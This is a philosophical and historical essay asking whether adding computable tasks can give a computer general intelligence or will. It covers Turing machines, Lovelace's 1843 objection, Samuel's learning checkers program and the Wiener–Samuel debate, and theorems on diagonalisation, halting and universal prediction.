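# Whether computing more tasks can add up to general intelligence and voluntary action

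## Computable functions, algorithms and general intelligence

The theory of computation and the philosophy of mind both bear on whether a computer could become generally intelligent, or come to act by its own choice, just by computing more tasks. One side holds that a computer with a program for every task is still only executing programs, so adding tasks brings it no closer to a mind or a will. The other side holds that some computer systems, especially those that learn from data, can become general and can pursue goals, and that running on algorithms doesn't count against this.

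People have argued since at least 1843, a century before the first electronic computers, about whether computing more tasks can add up to general intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Denning argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that software on digital computers will never reach human-level general intelligence, because much of what people know, such as how to play the violin well, cannot be encoded in a form that a machine could process. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, also reports his warning that networks of machines will probably develop an intelligence of their own, which would fall short of the human kind but could still do people severe harm. The two views are compatible, but explaining why requires some terms, most of them from the mathematical logic of the 1930s.

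### Functions, algorithms and a very small machine

A mathematical function pairs each permitted input with exactly one output. Squaring, for example, pairs 4 with 16, but this pairing doesn't specify how to calculate 16 from 4. An algorithm is a finite procedure for calculating an output from an input, made up of simple, fully specified steps that someone can carry out without judgement. A function is computable if some algorithm produces its output for every permitted input.

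Logicians also call such a procedure an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for one: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and doing so requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four conditions, but an instruction such as "think of a good opening line" fails the last because it requires ingenuity.

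By definition, the steps of a computation involve no insight, so critics who complain of this are right. People still dispute whether a great many such steps can together amount to something that no single step contains.

"Insight" is a vague word, though, and the British mathematician Alan Turing found an exact replacement for the whole list. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), Turing (1936) started from a person doing a calculation on paper and kept only what the calculation seemed to need. The result is now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next, which can include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one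 square left or right, and changing state. A table of rules covering these cases completely describes the machine.

A good first example is a parity checker, which determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The machine needs only two working states, here named Even and Odd, and a halting state.

| State | Scanned symbol | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
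| Even | 0 | 0 | right | Even |
| Even | 1 | 1 | right | Odd |
| Even | blank | 0 | none | Halt |
| Odd | 0 | 0 | right | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | 1 | right | Even |
| Odd | blank | 1 | none | Halt |

For the input 1011, the machine starts on the leftmost digit in state Even. It reads a 1, moves right and switches to Odd. It then reads a 0, moves right and stays in Odd. The next 1 switches it back to Even, and the last 1 switches it to Odd. In state Odd on the blank fifth square, the machine prints a 1, meaning "odd", and halts. This answer is correct because the string contains three 1s.

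The number three appears nowhere in this process, since only the machine's current state, one of two, carries over from one square to the next. The final 1 means "odd" only by convention among the people who use the machine. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, gives a similar example from ordinary computers, where the pattern 1010110 can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey. He distinguishes three levels at which the same computation can be described: the physical device, the algorithm, and the content that the symbols stand for. A statement can be true at one level and make no sense at another; for example, "odd" can describe a number that the symbols stand for, but not a transistor.

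### One machine for every program

The parity checker does only one job, but Turing then showed that a single fixed machine can do the job of any other Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains the construction in detail. One part of the universal machine's tape holds the other machine's table of rules, written as a string of symbols. Another part records the contents of that machine's tape, the position of its scanner and its current state. The universal machine searches the rules for the one that fits the recorded state and scanned symbol, writes down the situation that this rule leads to, and starts the search again.

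Changing the string on its tape makes a universal Turing machine perform a different task, while its table of instructions stays the same. That table can be tiny, and the encyclopedia article *Universal Turing machine* describes a machine by Yurii Rogozhin with only four states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

Turing (1950) argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, speed aside, one digital computer can do each new kind of computing if it is suitably programmed, so nobody needs to design a new machine for each. He compared the computer to a clerk who follows a book of rules, has no authority to deviate from them in any detail, and gets an altered book with each new job.

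A laptop is, for most purposes, a universal machine with a limited tape. Those who say a computer is "only executing algorithms" have a solid point, because installing more programs, however many, does not give the laptop a new kind of basic operation.

How much can such a machine compute? The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that whenever a function has an algorithm, some Turing machine computes it. The name also honours the American logician Alonzo Church, who arrived at an equivalent claim independently. Turing did not think that anyone could prove it, since "algorithm" in the everyday sense is not a mathematical term, although Saul Kripke and a few others have since argued that a proof is possible. The evidence for it is strong either way. Logicians have tried to make the everyday notion exact in very different ways, and every attempt has picked out the same class of functions. (Some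 functions lie outside that class and have no algorithm at all.)

The Church-Turing thesis concerns step-by-step procedures that a person could follow by rote, not everything that machines, physical systems or minds can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis gives examples of well-known philosophers overstating it. For instance, Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that Turing's results entail that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can display any systematic pattern of responses to its environment. Turing did not prove this. Concluding that a computer could do whatever a brain does requires the further premise that what the brain does is computable, and the opposite conclusion requires a further premise too.

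### Turning a task into a function

Most tasks that people care about aren't defined as functions to begin with. To make one computable, someone has to decide what information goes in and how to write it in symbols, define what counts as a correct output for each input, and find a procedure that gets from input to output.

The first two are trivial for parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines gives a harder example, deciding whether a digital source can be trusted. "Trust" needs a computational interpretation before anyone can look for an algorithm. Someone has to decide whether the input includes the source's past errors or who owns it, and what the right verdict is on a source that is careful about medicine and careless about politics. A programmer who answers these questions badly could still write a flawless procedure for the wrong function.

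The trainer of a neural network can give it examples of the desired function instead of writing a rule for the right outputs. Peter Denning and Ted Lewis, in American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), describe training a network on pairs, such as photographs of faces and the names of the people in them. The trainer hopes the network will also correctly identify people in photographs outside the training set.

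The claim "a computer can't do this task" is ambiguous. It may mean that the relevant knowledge can't be put into symbols, that nobody can specify the right answers, that no procedure exists, or just that nobody has found one yet. Denning means the first in his argument about the violinist. He calls this the representation problem, and his argument would stand even if every function that anyone managed to specify were computable.

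If a task has finitely many possible inputs, each with a right output, there is always an algorithm for it. The algorithm uses a table that lists every input beside its right output, and it works by finding the row for a given input and copying out the answer. This meets all four conditions for an effective method. The algorithm exists even if nobody knows the answers, because some way of filling in the table is correct. Replying sensibly to every possible ten-word remark is therefore a computable task, provided someone has settled which replies are sensible.

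The fact that such a table is computable does not settle whether machines can be intelligent. "Computable" here means computable in theory, with no limit on time or memory. If the vocabulary has 1,000 words, there are 1,000 choices for each of the ten positions in a remark, and the table needs 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ rows. A device that wrote a billion rows per second would take about thirty trillion years to finish. With thirty-word remarks the table would have 10⁹⁰ rows, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The ten-word table would also have no row for a remark of eleven words, and somebody would still have to supply all the replies, which was the original difficulty.

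A parity table for strings of 100 digits would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which again comes to about 10³⁰. The parity checker above handles all of these strings with six rules, and strings of 101 digits as well, because its rules capture a regularity that the table only lists case by case. Similarly, Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester computer of 1950 at about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nobody could have written out a table with an entry for each state, but the computer still worked.

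The lookup table therefore gives neither side a good argument. A table could in principle produce intelligent replies, but this does not show that anyone can build a machine that does, or that such a machine would have to be just an elaborate table. A program small enough to exist has to get its answers in some other way, and how it does so is a matter for investigation.

### What "general" means, and three separate questions

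Writers use "general intelligence" to mean at least two things. One is breadth of competence. Müller quotes a well-known version of this definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also gave it a mathematical form: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." A rival definition is efficiency at learning new tasks, meaning how little experience or instruction a system needs to become good at them. A system could meet the first definition without meeting the second, since a computer loaded with a million hand-written programs would have enormous breadth but might be unable to learn anything.

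With either definition in hand, the dispute about adding tasks divides into three questions that people often argue about as if they were one:

- Does the machine's basic operation ever change?
- Can its competence become general?
- Can it pursue goals and act voluntarily?

An ordinary digital computer can take on new tasks without any change in its basic operations, because it is a universal machine, able to run any program with the same set of instructions. It can still become more competent, as AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, shows. American Scientist reports that the same training method, in which the program plays against a copy of itself, brought it to grandmaster-level chess in 9 hours, competence in the Japanese game shogi in 12 hours, and mastery of Go in 13 days. Training turned a hopeless chess player into a strong one by changing only the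 stored numbers, while the chips kept doing the same kind of arithmetic on them.

Mastering three board games is far from general intelligence, and DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so the generality belonged to the learning method more than to any one trained player. Denning and Lewis call AlphaZero a significant breakthrough but deny that any machine built by 2019 had any intelligence. These objections concern how wide the competence is and how the machine acquired it, and they would apply equally if the chips worked in an entirely different way. The range of what AlphaZero's method could master grew while the chips' basic operation stayed the same. If that can happen on a small scale, the basic operation can't be what rules it out on a large scale.

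Whether a system has goals is also a separate question from how many tasks it can do. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature and does nothing else, so it has something like a goal but no breadth. The giant table of replies would have an answer to every ten-word remark, but apparently nothing that it is trying to bring about. Voluntary action requires more than steering towards an outcome. The agent must also act by choice and under its own control, which raises the old argument about free will.

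Denning denies that machines will have human-level general intelligence, but he expects networks of machines with "different concerns from us" to do harm. These claims are compatible, though one may doubt either. A system can be narrower than a person and still push effectively towards an outcome that nobody wanted, so accepting the first claim gives no reason to dismiss the second.

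## The objection that a machine only does what it is ordered to do, from 1843

The oldest argument that a computer only executes its instructions concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical calculator that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed to follow any sequence of arithmetical operations. Babbage lectured on the design in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. The next year the British mathematician Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. Nobody ever built the engine at full scale, so her notes are, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*, the fullest description of its more advanced powers.

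In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace contrasted the Analytical Engine with Babbage's earlier Difference Engine, which could only add and so could tabulate only a narrow family of functions. The Analytical Engine could also subtract, multiply and divide, and its orders came on punched cards like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom. With a new set of cards, the same mechanism could compute a new function. She thought the engine's powers were limited only by people's knowledge of mathematics, and that it might even compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between notes in a form it could operate on.

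She also warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. It "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote, and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a mathematical truth, and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

Lovelace thought a computer could produce results nobody knew beforehand, because its user needs to know only the series of operations. She saw great value in this for calculations too long for people to do reliably. Of about 295 coefficients describing the moon's motion that different astronomers had calculated, only 101 agreed exactly, and 14 differed even in sign. She also imagined people inventing formulas at random and getting results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she doubted this would be much more than a philosophical amusement.

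Her last example shows that a person can order every step of a procedure without knowing its results. It computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turn up in many parts of mathematics, using a formula that gives each one in terms of those before it. In the first round the formula reduces to 0 = −1/6 + B₁, so B₁ is 1/6. In the second it becomes 0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃ (she numbered them with odd numbers only), and substituting 1/6 for B₁ gives B₃ = −1/30. The engine would feed each result into the next round and could go on indefinitely, and nobody would have to know the hundredth number before the engine printed it. *Reading Note G* mentions that people now often call her table of steps for this the "first computer program".

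### Turing's replies

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950, and he began by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had quoted her remark the year before. Hartree thought her remark left open whether people could build electronic equipment that learns and so "thinks for itself". On this reading, Lovelace was describing the machines she knew, which gave her no evidence of this ability.

Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the Analytical Engine could mimic it, given a suitable program and enough speed and storage. Lovelace might therefore have been wrong about the machine she was describing. But this argument shows only that the Analytical Engine could match any other digital computer, and leaves open whether any of them originates anything.

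He also took up two variants of the objection. The first is that machines never do anything really new. He replied that people can't be sure their own "original work" didn't grow from a seed that a teacher planted. The second is that machines never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine, and he answered that the same would then be true of surprise at a person or a book.

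Turing suspected that the critics were assuming that anyone who has a fact in mind also has all its consequences in mind. His counterexample was a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried.

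Mark Halpern, who joined IBM as a programmer in 1957, complains in his essay *No Ghost in the Machine* (about 2020) that Turing never refuted Lovelace. He also calls "shabby" Turing's suggestion that Lovelace may not have meant to deny machines all originality, because she left out the word "only". Halpern argues that Turing knew she meant "only", since he later paraphrased her as saying that a machine can only do what we tell it to do.

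The accusation seems unfair because Turing never mentions the missing word in his reply to the objection. He comes closest when he remarks that Lovelace and Babbage were not obliged to claim everything they could have claimed. Halpern is mostly right on the larger point. Surprise is poor evidence of originality, and Lovelace had already allowed for unexpected results.

Turing's better reply comes later in the paper, where he proposes building a machine that learns. He estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and then educating it. The teacher would punish the machine to make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward it to make it more likely to. Because punishments and rewards carry very little information, the machine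 would also need to take instruction in some symbolic language. Experimenters would try one child machine after another, as in evolution by mutation, except that an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could look for a change that would fix it.

Turing had taught one machine a few things, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. If teaching a machine worked, Lovelace's sentence would still be true in a way, because somebody would have ordered the machine to change in response to its lessons. But her sentence would no longer help much in predicting what the machine would do.

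### How a checkers program outplayed its programmer

By 1960 there was a well-known example. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had been working since 1949 on programs that learn to play checkers (draughts), and one of them could beat him.

The program went through its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for a few turns, then scored each position it reached. It chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of features such as the difference in piece count and how freely the pieces could move.

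As a made-up example, suppose that each extra piece counts for 4 points and each extra available move for 1. A position where the program has one more piece but three fewer moves than its opponent scores 4 − 3 = 1. A position with equal pieces and two extra moves scores 2, so the program chooses the second position. Now suppose that positions with an extra piece led to more wins in the recorded games, and the program raises the weight of a piece to 6. The first position then scores 3 and the second still scores 2, so the program chooses the first, although nobody has told it to prefer that position.

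The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this kind of learning in general terms in 1960. The machine stops playing from time to time and uses the record of past games to calculate which weighting of the factors best distinguishes won games from lost and drawn ones. It then plays with the new weights, and tricks that used to beat it may stop working.

Samuel explained in *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that the program also learned by rote. It stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them, so when a position came up again, it could reuse the score and use its computing time to look further ahead. The program improved slowly but steadily, mainly in openings and endings. It tended to dawdle in the middle of the game because it could not tell a quick win from a slow one, so Samuel added a "sense of direction".

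American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Samuel's program gained experience by playing against people and against itself, and that strong players found it had no sustained strategy. Samuel could also draw on a large published literature of annotated games in which experts had marked the good moves, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*.

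Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead, the features and the procedure for adjusting the weights. He didn't supply the final weights, and he couldn't have supplied the program's skill, because it played better than he did.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Some researchers had hoped for this result. According to *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge argued in 1955 that a program might make good decisions even where its programmer did not adequately understand them. Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, drew a more worrying conclusion.

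In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 6 May 1960), Wiener rejected outright the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, checkers machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He took this as evidence that the machines had some originality and had escaped their makers' complete control.

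Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would understand it too late, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver reacts. He gave the example of a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also feared that militaries would train machines on war games, and that a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory didn't match what the country really wanted.

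He compared the problem to slavery, which he thought self-contradictory as well as cruel. A slaveholder wants the slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, except in rare malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

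Samuel denied that anything had come out of his program beyond what he had put in, even though the program was Wiener's best evidence. But the two men agreed about what the program did. Samuel had put in the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the weights came out of it. Samuel is right that nothing new came out if everything that follows from a procedure counts as "put in", but Wiener is right that a good deal did if only what the programmer knew or could do counts.

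Samuel's account implies that when his program trapped his last few pieces, the intention to trap them was indirectly his own. This isn't absurd, though it is odd, since he did want the program to win. But it explains where the aim came from and leaves open whether the program itself had one.

Wiener's warning also applies to machines without a will. The bottle factory does what its owner asked for, and he goes bankrupt because he asked for the wrong thing. Wiener blamed people as well. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said they might if people were unrealistic about them, and he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

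In 1952 Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity built into hardware, not from any "independent will". Samuel (1981) quoted this in draft comments on Wiener's work and called it still valid, but complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Wiener's 1960 examples mostly fit his 1952 view. Wiener and Samuel's real disagreement was over whether writing all the rules puts a programmer in control, and the checkers program provides at least a little support for Wiener's position.

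### The argument from elementary operations

Learning programs have improved enormously since Samuel's, but the objection survives in a form that better performance can't touch. Halpern gives the clearest version. It comes to this:

1. Every program reduces to elementary operations on bits, whatever language its author wrote it in.
2. A new program puts these operations in a new order and adds no new kind of operation.
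3. So a computer running the new program does nothing that it didn't do before.
4. So it doesn't think or decide, and no further program will make it do so.

Halpern uses Lovelace's objection to explain why computers keep doing things that look like thinking. He reads her as saying that a computer can do *only* what people know how to order it to do, but also *all* of it. Its feats grow more impressive because people keep discovering better algorithms, so he gives the people the credit. Anyone who credits the computer with the thought in its output, he says, should also expect to find an orchestra inside a CD player. He adds that speed strengthens the illusion of thought, just as a projector makes a series of still photographs look like movement.

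Halpern applies the argument to decisions as well as to thinking. He holds that whether a computer kills a man or dispenses a candy bar, its program caused it to, and the responsibility lies with the programmer or with the commander who sent it. A designer can add so many layers of processing that even the designer can't foresee the outcome, but Halpern thinks this makes the system hard to predict and doesn't give it any judgement.

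Halpern also applies the objection to systems that learn from examples. When a program has learned to recognise cats, nobody may know which features of a picture it relies on, and enthusiasts suggest that it might therefore be thinking. Halpern expects that researchers will find out how such programs work, and that the supposed breakthrough will then look like more software.

The statistician William Briggs makes a version of the same argument in *The Paper Test Shows Why AGI Is Not Possible*. He asks the reader to write every 1 and 0 in a computer on a large sheet of paper, do it again on a new sheet after each tick of the computer's clock, and then flip through the stack like a flipbook. The pages contain the same sequence of states that the computer went through. Briggs thinks the flipping paper obviously has no intelligence or will, and he sees no difference in the computer except that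 electricity does the flipping.

But a flip-book of a machine's run differs from the machine, as the parity checker from the previous section shows. A flip-book of its run on 1011 has six pages: one for the start, one after each digit, and one after it prints a 1 for "odd". If we change the last digit on the first page to 0, the other five pages stay the same and the book still ends with "odd". The machine, given 1010, would print a 0. The flip-book doesn't check parity, because what is on one page has no effect on what is on the next. Yet it exactly records a machine that does check parity, so we can't infer anything about the machine from the stupidity of the paper.

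Briggs could repair the argument by having somebody work out each page from the one before, using the machine's rules. That would be a real computation, though a slow one. His question about whether the intelligence is in the paper, the ink or the flipping is then a much weaker objection, because one could ask the same about the parity checking. The parity checking lies in how each page depends on the last, not in the ink.

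The feeling remains that a person shuffling paper obviously can't add up to a mind. Briggs says that size and speed make no difference, and in principle he is probably right, but they do affect how much anyone should trust that feeling. At one page per second, copying out one second of a three-gigahertz processor's work would take about 95 years, and nobody has any experience of what such a process could or couldn't amount to.

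### What a sorting program can do that its steps can't

Halpern's first two premises are true, at least of ordinary digital computers, and they support the conclusion that a computer's basic operation never changes. But the claim that the machine "does nothing that it didn't do before" is ambiguous. It could mean that the machine performs no new kind of operation, which follows from the premises. It could also mean that the machine has no new abilities, which doesn't follow unless a whole process can do only what its individual steps can do.

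A sorting program is enough to show the gap. One simple method goes along a list comparing each number with its right-hand neighbour, and swaps the two if the left one is larger. It repeats this until it gets through the whole list without a swap. Starting from 4, 1, 3, 2, it does the following:

| Comparison | Action | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | swap | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| 4 and 3 | swap | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
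| 4 and 2 | swap | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 1 and 3 | leave | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 3 and 2 | swap | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | leave | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

One more pass makes no swaps, and the program stops. No step in the table sorts a list by itself, since each involves only two neighbouring numbers. Swapping 3 and 2 finishes sorting this list, but the same swap would leave 3, 2, 1 out of order. The steps consist of even simpler operations on bits, which don't sort anything either.

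Still, installing a sorting program lets a computer put a thousand names in order, which it couldn't do before. The chip has gained no new operation, so the ability comes from the arrangement of the program's steps.

The film comparison fails for a similar reason. The pictures on a cinema screen only appear to move, but a sorting program really does put a list in order, and Samuel's program really did beat him.

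None of this shows that thinking is like sorting. Some limits on individual steps also limit the whole process. A machine that can only add even numbers to an even total will never reach an odd one. Halpern might say that thought is like this, and that operations without thought can only add up to more operations without thought. But he would need a reason to compare thinking to reaching an odd total rather than to sorting a list. The fact that computers run on elementary operations can't be that reason, because it is also true of the computer that sorts.

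### Neurons and levels of description

Brains can do things that their parts can't. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that a person is made of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". Anyone who accepts that people have minds therefore can't deny that a machine has one just because its parts are mindless.

List builds a more general reply on this, which is that the same system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. At one level a person is a physical system in which neurons fire and chemicals move about. That is the right description for some medical purposes, but it won't explain why people turn up for work or vote as they do. For that we need their beliefs and aims. The same holds for a computer, and no software engineer could manage without describing it at the level of its applications. If describing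 a system by its goals explains what it does, List argues, then the existence of a lower-level description in terms of algorithms doesn't make the description by goals false. (He uses this to argue that artificial systems could have free will, which needs further conditions.)

Samuel resisted the parallel with neurons by denying that human action is mechanical in the way a machine's is. Briggs argues instead that a computer has discrete states that change at the ticks of a clock, while a brain changes continuously and has no clock, so nobody could write out a brain's states on paper, however much paper they had.

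Turing had considered something close to this in 1950, and he agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine. He answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would answer if asked for the value of π, but it could give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

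Turing's answer concerns only what an interrogator can detect, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks continuity matters for its own sake. But Briggs gives little reason to think it does. Even if he is right that brains are continuous, one protein drifting continuously about a cell doesn't think any more than a transistor does, and it is as hard to say where thinking happens in a brain as in a computer. The brain still has to get its abilities from the organisation of parts that lack them, which computers supposedly can't do.

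The critics' better answer is that the higher levels of a program exist only for the people who use it. Halpern points out that instructions in a programming language can look like human language, but the computer can't execute them until they are translated into machine code, which deals only with groups of bits. A person who can read Dante only in translation doesn't understand Italian. On this view, "list", "move" and "winning position" are labels that help programmers keep track of the bits, and describing the machine by its goals adds another label. A brain is different, because people have thoughts whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe them that way.

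List considers a critic of this sort, who says it may be useful to talk *as if* a machine were an agent but that it is really only a mechanism. He replies that usefulness is evidence. Physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain what they see without it. Likewise, if people can't explain a machine's behaviour well without ascribing goals to it, that is a reason to think it has them. A critic can fairly answer that goals might be a convenient summary for people who can't follow billions of operations. The strength of List's evidence depends on the system and on how poorly its behaviour can be explained without goals.

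The critics' answer is strongest on questions of meaning. The parity checker's final 1 had its meaning by convention. Whether the sorting program has put numbers into ascending or descending order also depends on a convention about which patterns of bits stand for which numbers. If all of a program's higher levels depended on convention in this way, nothing in the machine could be a belief or a goal.

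The objection is much weaker when applied to a machine's effects on its surroundings. People may have to supply the meaning of the symbols in the control program of Wiener's factory, but the warehouse can fill up with bottles without anyone interpreting anything.

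## What computability theory proves about machines and minds, from 1936

New arrangements of the same elementary operations can give a computer new abilities, but logicians proved in the 1930s that some abilities are beyond every arrangement. Critics of machine intelligence have drawn on these theorems ever since. Nobody seriously disputes the theorems, but deriving a limit on machine intelligence from them requires an extra premise, and the premises critics have offered are much less secure.

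### A list that no algorithm can complete

Some programs run forever on certain inputs and never give an answer. A computable function is *total* if it has an answer for every input. Suppose somebody has an algorithm that lists all the total computable functions on whole numbers and nothing else. Given the number 1, it produces a program for the first function on the list, f₁; given 2, it produces a program for f₂; and so on. The top left corner of the list might look like this:

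| Function | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (always 0) | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ (doubles the input) | 2 | **4** | 6 | 8 |
| f₃ (squares the input) | 1 | 4 | **9** | 16 |
| f₄ (1 if odd, 0 if even) | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

Adding 1 to each number on the bold diagonal gives 1, 5, 10, 1, the first four values of a new function g. This function can't be f₁, because the two differ on input 1. It can't be f₂, because they differ on input 2, and so on for every function in the list.

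But g is computable, because a program can find g(n) by using the listing algorithm to get the program for fₙ, running it on n, and adding 1. Every program on the list always gives an answer, so g does too. It is therefore a total computable function, and the list should contain it. If it were in row m, then g(m) would equal fₘ(m), but by definition it also equals fₘ(m) + 1, which is impossible. So there is no such listing algorithm. Logicians call this method of proof diagonalisation.

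Adding g to the list doesn't help, because the same diagonal construction produces a computable function missing from the longer list. Building the diagonal step into the listing algorithm doesn't help either, because the result is still an algorithm and its list also omits a computable function. This looks like a proof of what the critics say, since some computable function is always missing however many tasks a programmer adds, even by an automated method.

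The universal machine undermines this conclusion. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction*, an algorithm can easily list all programs if the list may include those that never finish on some inputs. It goes through every string of symbols in order and keeps the valid programs. This list includes a program for every computable function, and one universal machine can run them all. The diagonal argument no longer works, because if program m never finishes on input m, there is no output to add 1 to, and so no contradiction.

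A universal machine can already run any function that a diagonal argument would add. Nobody can complete a list of programs that are all guaranteed to always give an answer. That is a real limit, but it doesn't show that any computable task is beyond the machine.

### The halting problem

No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Turing proved a version of this in 1936, and diagonalisation gives a short proof. The task of determining whether a program halts is called the halting problem. Because no algorithm solves it, we can't use one to produce the guaranteed list by taking all programs and crossing out those that sometimes run forever.

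Number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that an algorithm H always determines correctly whether a program halts on an input. Then we could write a program that takes a number n and uses H to check whether program n halts on input n. If it does, our program runs program n on n and outputs the result plus 1. Otherwise, it outputs 0. Our program always halts, and it must have some number, m. Since program m halts on input m, its output there must be one more than itself. No number is one more than itself, so H can't exist.

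William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that one program may well be able to detect infinite loops in certain other programs; the theorem rules out only a single program that does this for every program. Running a program to see whether it halts doesn't solve the problem, because a program still running after a year may just be slow.

People aren't obviously better than machines at telling whether a program will halt. A simple program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742.

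### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument against programs that learn, which seem to escape the earlier arguments because they can pick up functions nobody put on a list. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones.

In Sterkenburg's simplified version, a predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and gives a probability for each possible next digit. Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually learn every computable pattern. No predictor can meet both requirements. For any computable predictor, we can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor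 is, but the predictor never learns it.

Shane Legg, whose definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter came up earlier, proved a similar theorem in 2006. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that for every computable predictor that guesses 0 or 1 at each step, there is a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever digit has come up more often so far, and guesses 1 if there is a tie. The count starts tied, so it guesses 1, and we make the first digit 0. Now 0 is ahead, so it guesses 0, and we make the second digit 1. The count is tied again, so the same two steps repeat. The sequence comes out as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the predictor gets every digit of this simple pattern wrong. We could add a rule for alternating digits, but the same method would produce another sequence to defeat the new predictor. Legg shows that even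 for any computable predictor that uses chance, some computable sequence keeps its success rate at about that of a coin toss.

He also showed that for any length n, there is a computable predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits, given unlimited time and data. Such a predictor must be at least roughly n bits long. If it were much shorter, a program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction would also be shorter than n bits, and it would generate a sequence the predictor can't learn. So no short program can learn everything, but there is no fixed limit on what programs can learn.

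(Nobody should expect to build Legg's predictor, though. Its program has to contain the exact number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing digits forever, and there is no general method for finding that number. Like the table of replies to every ten-word remark, the predictor exists whether or not anybody can write it down.)

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed methods of prediction that would learn every computable pattern, but the methods are not computable. Their defenders say that computers can approximate them. Sterkenburg replies that anyone who uses such an approximation has to stop refining it to make a prediction. If the rule for stopping is computable, the whole method is computable too, so it fails to learn some computable pattern. If the rule isn't computable, a computer can't carry out the method. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

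### Does "general" have to mean "every pattern"?

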